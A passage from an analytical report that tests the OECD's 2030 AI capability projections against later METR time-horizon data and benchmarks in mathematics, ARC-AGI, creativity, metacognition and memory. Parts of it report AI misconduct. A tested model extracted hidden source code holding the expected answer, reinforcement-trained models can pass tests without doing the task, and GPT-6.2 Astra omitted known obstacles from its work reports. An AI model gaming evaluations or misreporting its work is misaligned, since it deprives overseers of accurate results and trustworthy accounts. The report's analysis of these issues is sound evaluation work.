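Several of the other rows imply a longer projection. The 17-day figure for mathematics implies about 63 months, the figures for computer use and the robot arm fit about 65, and driving needs about 70 in the slowing and accelerating scenarios. This may be because each projection starts from the date of that benchmark's best result, though the paper doesn't mention different start dates. GPT-5, which set the software value, came out in August 2025, whereas METR's data on computer use only ran to March of that year.

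A few figures don't fit even then. For web navigation, 14 days in the continuing scenario implies nearly three hours in the slowing scenario, whatever the start date, but the paper gives one hour. For driving, one day in the continuing scenario would require 79 months, longer than the other two driving figures allow.

The "1 month" for science questions in the continuing scenario is almost certainly missing a ">" sign, because the slowing scenario already has more than a month and faster progress can't lead to a shorter task length. The calculated value is about 7,800 years. It is hard to say what a science question of that length would be, which illustrates why the paper needed a limit.

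In the accelerating scenario, the formula reaches infinity before mid-2030 for science, mathematics, computer use and web navigation. For science, this happens in November 2027, 25 months after the start. Because of the limit, ">1 month" appears both for software, where the formula gives ten years, and for these four tasks, where it no longer gives an answer.

This doesn't undermine the scenario scores much, because Hobbs and colleagues used the extrapolations as one of many inputs and relied more on literature and experts. But it is a reason not to quote the individual figures as findings, especially those for web navigation and driving.

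### What METR has measured since

METR kept measuring AI models' time horizons on software tasks after the OECD paper's cut-off, so this projection can be compared with later results. In November 2025, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, close to the OECD's curves, but the next measurements were far above them.

| Model | Date | METR's 50% horizon | "Accelerates" curve at that date |
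|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 4.6 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | 7.0 hours |

The two Claude models are from Anthropic. The May 2026 reading is the hardest to reconcile with the OECD's projections because all four scenarios give the same horizon for that month. In each scenario, the horizon doubles once in the first seven months, and the scenarios diverge only afterwards. The 16-hour reading was more than three times as long as the projected horizon, and the accelerating scenario doesn't reach 16 hours until spring 2027.

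The starting value explains less of this than it first appears to. The text of the OECD paper gives GPT-5's time horizon as 217 minutes, but the projection starts from 137. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes. The projection therefore starts from the right number, and the "217" looks like a misreading of "2:17".

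METR's revised set of tasks matters more. METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with 228 in January 2026, increasing the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 without any change in the model, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because older models scored lower and newer ones higher, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets don't measure quite the same thing.

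Starting the accelerating curve from 214 minutes raises its value for February 2026 to about 5.2 hours. That is just inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives as 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. From this measurement alone, one couldn't rule out that AI was still on the accelerating curve.

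These numbers are also based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the revised set and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the horizons calculated for the best models are too high as well.

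Claude Mythos Preview's result is harder to explain as noise, because 16 hours is more than double the 7.1 hours that the corrected curve gives for May. But Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as reaching the upper edge of METR's range. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, so no conclusion should rest on how far above 16 hours the model might be.

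Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts, so a rule that made sense when most failures didn't involve cheating no longer gave a clear number.

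METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra had already reached about two-thirds of the horizon that the slowing scenario gives for mid-2030.

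### Whether progress is accelerating

The horizons don't show that the accelerating scenario is coming true, because a constant doubling time of about half the seven months the OECD assumed is enough to explain them. Starting from GPT-5's revised 214 minutes in August 2025, doubling every 3.6 months gives about 44 hours after 13 months, which is close to the reading for Astra. The main problem with the projection seems to be its seven-month doubling time.

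Better evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR reviewed from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own work, but was very unsure of that share.

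In the OECD's accelerating scenario, the doubling time halves in 35 months. If METR is right, one leading company achieved a similar speed-up in about a year. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index behind its estimate measures tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement.

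Ramez Naam makes a stronger version of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that real research inside OpenAI and Google is much messier than METR's tasks, and that AI can handle only far shorter pieces of it. He finds that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company. An 80% horizon is also shorter than a 50% one, but their growth rates should be comparable. A slower rate on real work would matter more to most employers than a faster rate on tests.

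METR's November update supports part of his case. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The rapid trend applies to checkable tasks, and it isn't clear how much of it carries over to work that needs judgement.

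The software projection for 2030 needs a new starting value and a shorter doubling time. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months gives a horizon of several hundred thousand hours by mid-2030, or more than a century of full-time work. With the OECD's doubling time of seven months, the horizon is about 3,400 hours, or a little under two years of full-time work. Neither number should be taken literally, but even the lower one is almost six times the OECD's 580 hours.

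### Why horizons don't convert into levels

No fixed number of doublings in task length raises AI by one OECD level, so a forecaster can't put METR's readings straight into a capability profile.

A task's length doesn't determine its difficulty. Unloading a dishwasher takes a few minutes and is a level 4 manipulation task, while helping someone to dress may not take much longer but is level 5. A level 1 robot can move cereal boxes for a week, but METR wouldn't count that as a long task, because it treats a job that divides into independent pieces as many short ones. A robot with a ten-minute horizon could therefore have almost any manipulation score, depending on which ten-minute tasks it could do.

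In the continuing scenario, for example, the simulated robot arm has a horizon of two days, while manipulation is only at level 3. This is partly because a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle. The horizon can grow a thousandfold in the simulator while the physical score rises by one.

The OECD also requires AI to perform consistently at a level, whereas METR's 50% horizon allows it to fail half the time. At METR's average slope, an 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as a 50% horizon, which is consistent with the 26 minutes that the OECD paper gives for GPT-5. Work such as bookkeeping might call for a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

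METR's tasks also leave out much of what the levels describe. They are self-contained, and a program can mark the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences that METR acknowledges: none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, few require AI to economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since a system that can finish a week-long programming task is more useful than one limited to hour-long tasks. But the differences he lists do explain why a longer software horizon can't raise the score for social interaction and is weak evidence about metacognition.

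Memory raises a similar problem. METR compares AI with someone who has little or no background in the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced employee may do the same task much faster because she remembers doing similar work before. METR's horizon measures how well AI does without that experience, while the OECD's category for knowledge, learning and memory partly covers whether AI can acquire it.

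A rough conversion might still be possible for a single category, such as problem solving, if the OECD repeatedly rated the same systems that METR tests. One could then see whether AI tended to reach level 3 at a time horizon of, say, ten hours or a hundred. The existing scores can't provide one such data point, because the 2024 problem-solving score was based on logic programs, and METR measures language models.

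## Projecting language, problem solving and creativity

Most recent progress in language, problem solving and creativity has come from language models, which had abundant text to learn from. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the data used to train leading models has grown 2.6-fold per year since 2010, and the computing power has grown more than fourfold per year. For most of that time, models improved at a fairly predictable rate as they became larger and were trained on more data.

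By 2025 it was less clear how much models gained from being larger. Accounts from people who worked on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, suggest that it gained less from its extra size than they had hoped. Others dispute this, pointing out that it scored well above earlier models on many benchmarks. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was producing large gains. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 42% on a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, while GPT-5, which does, scored 99.6%.

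### How training on checkable tasks works

The training repeats a simple loop:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model tries each problem several times and writes out its reasoning. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. The program marks each attempt. Developers may also reward correct steps along the way, which they call process supervision.
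4. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that reasoning like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely.
5. The adjusted model tries again, and developers add harder problems as it improves.

Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to write example solutions, so a system can find methods that no person has shown it. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used reinforcement learning, played moves that commentators found creative and unlike those of human Go players.

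The loop needs some attempts to succeed. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 5% chance per try, 16 tries give a 56% chance of at least one success. If the chance per try is one in 10,000, that falls to about 0.16%, and nearly all the computing power goes on attempts that earn no reward. Problems that the model always solves are no more useful. In a common version of the method, each attempt is rewarded relative to the average for that problem, so the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same mark. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

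Training a model also requires a reliable way to mark its answers. A program can quickly check a sum, but it can't easily measure whether a lesson helped a pupil or a building suits its users. Human graders can judge such work, though they are slow and sometimes miss mistakes. Another AI model can grade faster, but the system may then learn to write whatever that model scores highly. Checking by program can also reward the wrong thing, since faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer and a model may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task.

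Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from reasoning training seem to generalise less well than gains from pretraining. This is plausible because pretraining on text from the whole internet covers almost every subject, while reasoning training covers only problems whose answers someone can check.

### Mathematics and the benchmark ceiling

Few subjects suit the loop as well as mathematics. About five years ago, OpenAI gave a set of simple word problems to one of its models and to a group of children aged nine to 12. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, the children scored 60% and the model 55%, and the researchers were elated. By 2023, the same test was easy for OpenAI's top model.

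FrontierMath is a much harder set of problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The best systems solved 2% of it in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In July 2025 Epoch added a group of research-level problems called Tier 4, and the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in henry's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). At least one AI has therefore solved each Tier 4 problem at least once, but this doesn't mean that one model solves all of them every time.

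Projecting the odds of success on FrontierMath works better than drawing a straight line through the scores. The odds rose about twelvefold in a year, from 1:49 (a score of 2%) to 1:4 (20%). The same rise each year gives scores of 75% in 2026 and 97% in 2027, while a straight line reaches 100% in about 2030. The odds projection is closer to what happened, but its curve flattens near 100% however fast AI is improving, so two models that both score 99% may differ enormously on harder problems.

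The usual remedy is a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents one built from unsolved mathematics problems. Bloom chose 68 problems from 652 open ones on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each AI had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none.

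The new test leaves room for progress, but its scale has no obvious connection to the old one's. Scores of nearly 100% on Tier 4 and 3% on Erdős problems don't show how much harder the Erdős problems are. To link the scales, a forecaster needs scores from several models on both tests before results on the old one approach 100%. Even then, the link may hold only for the kinds of problem that both tests contain.

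AI had already solved some famous open problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom wanted more systematic evidence. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that companies announce successes but not failures, often without disclosing the cost or how much mathematicians helped. If a company announces ten solutions, it matters whether its model tried 20 problems or 20,000.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *New Math from OpenAI*, by the commentator thezvi, the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and averaged about three hours of computing per solution found. By one ranking, it solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs. These results don't contradict Astra's 3%, because the model, problems and budget were all different.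 But they suggest that the Erdős benchmark may soon have no room left for progress.

### ARC-AGI and the two harnesses

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, test whether AI can work out what an unfamiliar task requires, whereas a mathematics problem usually comes with a clear question. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, finds the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The foundation had between two and ten members of the public attempt each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people without any training. A typical person might still not solve them all.

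ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games and gives no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra did this with fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But its score depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and tools.

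| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the context window.

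TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. This suggests that with the Standard harness it lost most of its points because it couldn't keep its intermediate work, and that extra reasoning made up for only part of the loss. Similarly, retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

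For a trend, only scores from the same harness are comparable. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a huge gain in one generation. But many reports, including TNW's own at first, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. A projection from those two numbers would count the effect of changing the harness as an improvement in the model.

The higher score still helps estimate what AI can do in practice, since TNW reports that any developer can use the features behind it. It also leaves little room for higher scores on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize doesn't regard this as proof of AGI. The benchmark's games are closed and deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation thinks the games don't capture the open-ended complexity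 of the real world.

### What the OECD levels for problem solving require

The OECD defines its problem-solving levels mainly by how much of the problem someone has already set out, and less by how hard the remaining work is. Research mathematics is extremely hard, but FrontierMath problems are stated in precise technical language, which is typical of level 2. A child's word problem about sharing apples is closer to level 3, because the solver has to turn an everyday situation into arithmetic. AI could therefore improve from 5% to 100% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 without moving up a level.

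| Level | Requirement | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Solve problems stated in a field's technical terms | Met in mathematics, well beyond most experts |
| 3 | Solve mathematical, scientific or medical problems stated in everyday terms | Looks met for exam-style questions |
| 3 | Solve social and ethical problems that someone has described directly | Not tested by FrontierMath or ARC-AGI |
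| 4 | Solve everyday problems and some professional ones, in fields such as law and medicine | Partly met when the task comes with a detailed brief |
| 4 | Learn from past experience | ARC-AGI-3 tests this only within a game |
| 4 | Notice a problem in a complex social setting and work out an approach | Not tested by FrontierMath or ARC-AGI |
| 5 | Solve unstructured problems that span several fields and affect one another | Not tested by FrontierMath or ARC-AGI |

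The hallucination that kept language models below level 3 in 2024 has become less common but hasn't gone away. On a knowledge benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for the model it replaced, according to TNW. Experts rating AI today would probably still give it a 3 for problem solving, at least for technical subjects. The OECD's slowing scenario projects the same score for 2030.

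Level 4 is much harder to judge. It includes noticing that a problem exists, as when a manager realises that two colleagues have stopped sharing information. A benchmark can hardly test this in the usual way, because asking the question reveals that there is a problem.

### Whether success carries over to open-ended work

Rapid progress in mathematics is a guide to problem solving as a whole only if skills from checkable tasks carry over to messier ones. Otherwise, a forecaster needs separate projections for well-defined and open-ended problems.

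Some evidence from professional work supports carry-over. GDPval, a 2025 benchmark, used digital tasks from 44 occupations, including industrial engineering and nursing. In 47.6% of comparisons, expert graders rated the best AI's work as good as or better than a human's. The tasks were well specified, but much more varied than those in a mathematics exam.

Newer models have improved further on work of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal successor to GDPval. Its pass rate on a benchmark of legal assignments was more than twice that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. These figures come from OpenAI. On another benchmark, which requires finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered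 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

There is also evidence that gains in one area do not carry over to others, even between mathematics and software, where results are easy to check. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, with separate versions for different subjects. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

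Artificial Analysis found similarly mixed results when Astra came out. Compared with its predecessor, it gained about 80 Elo points on long knowledge-work tasks, enough to win roughly 61% of head-to-head comparisons. It lost about as many points on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value, and got worse at banking support and scientific programming. A purely general improvement wouldn't produce losses like these, though OpenAI may also have traded some skills for others.

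Users don't always notice the gains either. GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics, yet people who compared answers on a public ranking site did not prefer it. This may be partly because many users found GPT-5 colder and most people don't ask chatbots competition questions. The commentator thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in several ways. One possible reason comes from OpenAI's own tests, in which the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That matters most in open-ended tasks, where a person may have little besides the report to judge the work by.

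On balance, some skill carries over, but too unevenly for a mathematics trend to represent the whole category. Even the favourable evidence covers only part of the gap, because each task in the legal benchmark comes with a detailed brief and a list of requirements, so someone has already decided what the client needs. A law firm could infer from the benchmark that AI will draft more of its documents by 2030. AI's ability to interview a confused client and work out that the real dispute is with someone else should have a separate projection that is slower and much more uncertain.

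### Language outside English

Progress in language is uneven in a different way, because a model can do a task well in English and poorly in another language. AI matches human translators on one benchmark of translation quality for widely spoken languages, but it does substantially worse on reasoning tasks in languages with little written text, as Hobbs and colleagues report.

Reasoning training can't fully make up for the missing text. The answer to an equation is the same in every language, so a program can mark it as easily in Quechua as in English, but the model still has to understand the question. Translating the question into English first would help with an equation, but it would help less with a legal complaint whose meaning depends on local customs or tone.

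The OECD's language scale requires a variety of languages at level 3, some with few written resources at level 4, and the ability to learn any language on the fly from a small amount of data at level 5. AI reaches level 4 in language by 2030 in both the slowing and the continuing scenarios, but a trend based on English benchmarks can't show whether it will meet the requirement for other languages. The OECD also warns that benchmarks have linguistic and cultural biases, so the gap between AI's performance in English and in other languages is hardest to measure where it is probably largest. A government whose citizens mostly speak such a language should project AI's progress in that language separately and expect it to come later.

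### Why creativity is the hard case

A standard creativity test might involve listing as many unusual uses for a household object as possible. In the studies that Hobbs and colleagues review, AI systems match or beat people on such tests in both the number and originality of their ideas. They also do better than people on some puzzles that have a single answer and require sudden insight.

But their ideas are less varied and tend to cluster around the same themes. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot for a story idea, and judges find every idea more original than the average human one. If 60 of the ideas are about a lighthouse keeper, the collection is still less varied than 100 ideas that people came up with themselves. A test that scores each answer separately would not measure this lack of variety.

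Training helps explain why models' ideas cluster. Pretraining favours likely words and reinforcement learning favours approaches that have earned rewards, so neither encourages a model to give different users different ideas. Developers could reward variety, but random nonsense is also varied, so they would still need a way to tell which unusual ideas were good. AI is weaker than people at this judgement and at weighing originality against feasibility.

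The gap looks widest in open-ended work. Readers rated short stories by GPT-4 and GPT-4o as less novel and more alike than stories by people. Both models are old now, so the difference may have shrunk. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra writes more specifically and with less filler, but it could still give different users similar plots. The high scores on standard tests may also be inflated, because versions of those tests are online and could have been in the training data.

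Mathematics provides the best new evidence that AI can be creative. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had helped to find. A counterexample to a well-known conjecture seems to be work that advances human thought, which the OECD had doubted language models could produce.

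The originality of the AI's work remains hard to judge. Tao describes a range from repeating a published solution to combining known techniques in ways that count as real research. Human mathematicians combine known techniques too, so this alone doesn't make the AI's work uncreative. But because a result may repeat a published solution, someone has to compare each one with the existing literature before counting it as a surprise.

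The mathematical results are a good reason to raise the OECD's creativity rating for language models from 2 to 3, at least in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about level 4, which creativity reaches by 2030 if progress continues, because people mostly chose the problems, and mathematicians or Lean checked the proofs. A novelist chooses a subject and judges the draft without a proof checker, and there is no trend yet for projecting when AI will do the same.

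## Projecting metacognition, memory and social interaction

Metacognition, memory and social interaction are hard to project for the same reason as creativity. Hardly anyone has run the same test on several generations of AI. METR's software task horizons cover models going back to 2019, but researchers who study self-monitoring or learning from experience usually write a new test with its own unit of measurement and run it once, on that year's models.

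Results from different tests of continual learning, or learning from use, have little in common. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists six earlier systems and benchmarks, all since 2024, and adds another. One benchmark has AI forecast world events from news presented in chronological order, and another gives it a sequence of software repairs, so a score on the first can't extend a trend in scores on the second.

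Burnell and colleagues also point out that many of the good benchmarks are fully public. The questions may have entered the training data, so scores may rise partly because newer models were trained on those questions.

A projection to 2030 therefore requires judging both where AI is now and how fast it will improve. The OECD concedes that many researchers may disagree even with its ratings of AI's abilities in 2024. Recent experiments can't establish the missing trend, but they show what is holding AI back, and some of these obstacles look easier to remove than others.

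### Knowing what one knows

The OECD's metacognition category combines confidence calibration, noticing one's own errors and picking out relevant information. People, too, can be good at one of these and poor at another. A doctor may rightly feel only 70% sure of a diagnosis and still not notice that she has written down the wrong dose.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested calibration in 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, then compared the models in pairs. If models can judge their own strengths, then when Claude says yes and Gemini says no, Claude should do better on that question. Across six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each, the model that said yes did better barely more often than chance, and the small remaining effect disappeared once they allowed for some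 models being better overall. The models' answers reflected a shared pattern of which factual questions are hard for language models, but little about each model's particular strengths.

Moran and Whiting asked reasoning models whether they could solve a mathematics problem, then read the models' reasoning and found that they had tried to solve it. Mathematics was therefore not the exception it had seemed to be. Attempting a problem is a sensible way to find out whether you can solve it, but it doesn't help you decide whether to start a task that takes a week.

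Training can improve calibration considerably. Yax, Palminteri and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Some of the rise may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models stated it in words, while the researchers read it from the trained models' internal activity.

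On questions unlike those in training, however, the models' confidence mostly tracked how consistently they answered. A model that almost always picks B when the right answer is C will therefore report high confidence in a wrong answer. After training on medical questions, one model's confidence on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.81 with its accuracy and 0.94 with its consistency. On arithmetic, where the new questions were much closer to those in training, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

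Calibration could improve quickly in subjects that have many questions with known answers, because a program can mark a confidence estimate as easily as an answer. There is less reason to expect the same pace on unfamiliar problems, where a warning that the system may be wrong would be most useful.

A model also has to act on its confidence. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models' stated confidence did not guide whether they declined a question, even when the penalties for error made declining the best choice. It also cites other researchers who found that internal confidence signals do drive such decisions. Tests that rely on a model's self-reports may therefore underestimate the information it has.

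### Noticing mistakes

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four models to state their confidence at each step while solving mathematics problems. In 15,200 attempts, Theron identified 2,017 reasoning errors on problems that were within the models' ability. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.56 at distinguishing wrong steps from sound ones. Their average confidence at the first error was between 95.1% and 99.9%.

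The four models are small and much less capable than the leading ones, so the numbers may not apply to stronger models. Larger models might notice more of their errors, but these results don't show whether they do.

Models seem better at correcting errors than at looking for them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of fourteen models that anyone can download. The models often corrected an error from a user or a tool but not the identical error in their own output. This blind spot averaged 64.5%, and adding the word "Wait" to the model's output reduced it by 89.3%, which would leave about 7%.

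When Theron also inserted doubt after correct steps, the models abandoned sound reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points. A prompt to reconsider is therefore useful only if there is a way to determine when the model should use it.

The way researchers present an error also affects the self-correction score. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), models rejected a wrong claim from their own reasoning much more often when the researchers relabelled it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Only explicit rejections counted as corrections. Models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so relabelling led to more explicit rejections without improving the final answers. A developer could therefore raise a self-correction score by changing the software around the model, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

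### Choosing relevant information

Few tests measure directly whether AI can tell what matters. Moran and Whiting came close. After a model had answered correctly with all the information in front of it, they asked whether it could have done so without the extra context. The models' replies had much the same overall structure as the predictions models made beforehand, so they also revealed little about what each model needed.

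A better indication comes from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, who gave AI systems sequences of related tasks. In one version a system could see its whole history. In another, the model kept a notepad and had to decide for itself what was worth writing down. They measured how much each system gained from experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

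If a system scores 0.6 without its history and 0.7 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with the full history and 18.2% with the notepad. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with the notepad. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% with the full history and 9.4% with the notepad, but that difference is within the margin of error.

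Two of the three models seem to have left out information from their notes that they later needed. The test is hard because a note-taker has to guess what a future task will require. It is also realistic, since any assistant that works for years will have to discard most of what it sees.

### What longer tasks show about self-monitoring

Task horizons have grown quickly, and it is tempting to conclude that AI must be getting better at staying on course. A little arithmetic shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake with probability *e* at each step and catches a share *c* of its mistakes in time. The chance of completing *n* steps is

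(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ,

which falls to 50% at roughly *n* = 0.69/(*e*(1 − *c*)).

With a 2% error rate and no self-correction, the agent has an even chance of completing about 35 steps. If it learns to catch half its mistakes, the number of steps doubles to about 69. The agent would reach the same horizon if it caught no mistakes but made half as many, as it might after more training on similar tasks, even though its metacognition would be no better.

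Software complicates this further because an agent can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, without having to notice the problem itself. An agent that writes a grant application or plans an office move gets no such signal until much later, if ever.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that developers are training agents to break down tasks, follow plans and judge their own uncertainty, so some of the improvement may well be real self-monitoring. But the experiments on calibration and error detection suggest that much of the improvement is specific to the trained tasks. Researchers could test this by giving agents long jobs in an unfamiliar field, planting errors in the agents' earlier work, removing all automatic checks and counting how many errors the agents catch. Repeating the test with each new model would provide the missing trend.

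The distinction hardly matters to an employer whose work resembles the training tasks, but it matters a good deal for the 2030 score because the OECD's higher levels require AI to cope with unfamiliar situations. On current evidence, a 3, as in the slowing scenario, looks like a safer central guess than the 4 in the continuing scenario. A 4 would require self-monitoring to spread well beyond the subjects in which developers can grade it.

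### Four ways for AI to remember

Language models mostly stop learning after training. Developers can still give them new information in several ways, each with a different drawback.

| Method | How it works | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The model reads earlier material along with the current request | Everything that fits, for one session | All of it when the session ends or the window overflows |
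| Stored notes | The system saves information to a database and looks it up later | Whatever it saved, for as long as the database exists | Anything it didn't save or fails to find |
| Fine-tuning | Developers train the existing model further on new data | New facts, skills or styles, in the model itself | Sometimes older abilities; also whatever happens after the training |
| Full retraining | Developers build a new model from old and new data together | Knowledge that the model can combine freely | Everything after the data were collected |

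The largest context windows in 2025 could hold about eight average novels, or 720,000 words at 90,000 words each. An assistant that reads and writes 20,000 words a day would fill that window in 36 days. It might start to miss details long before then, because language models tend to focus on recent or prominent material and can overlook relevant information in the middle.

Stored notes last longer, but they work best for things that someone can write down, such as "This client wants invoices on the first of the month." They work poorly for a feel for when the client is about to complain, which a person would pick up from experience without putting it into words.

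Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so what the model learns doesn't have to fit in its context window. But the same parameters also hold its older knowledge. Researchers found in 1989 that training a neural network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned first, a problem now called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it, for example by mixing old examples into the new training or by adding a small set of new parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. They can also edit a single fact in a model, but this may have side effects that are hard to predict.

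Full retraining avoids the problem of learning in sequence, but it is very expensive. The resulting model still stops learning when training ends, and one model for millions of users can't absorb what each of them taught it. People usually decide when to retrain or fine-tune a model and on what data, whereas a new employee learns from every working day without anyone arranging it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes all of these methods with one formula. A system has parameters θ and a saved state *s*, such as notes and reusable procedures, and an update rule *U* changes them in response to experience *e*:

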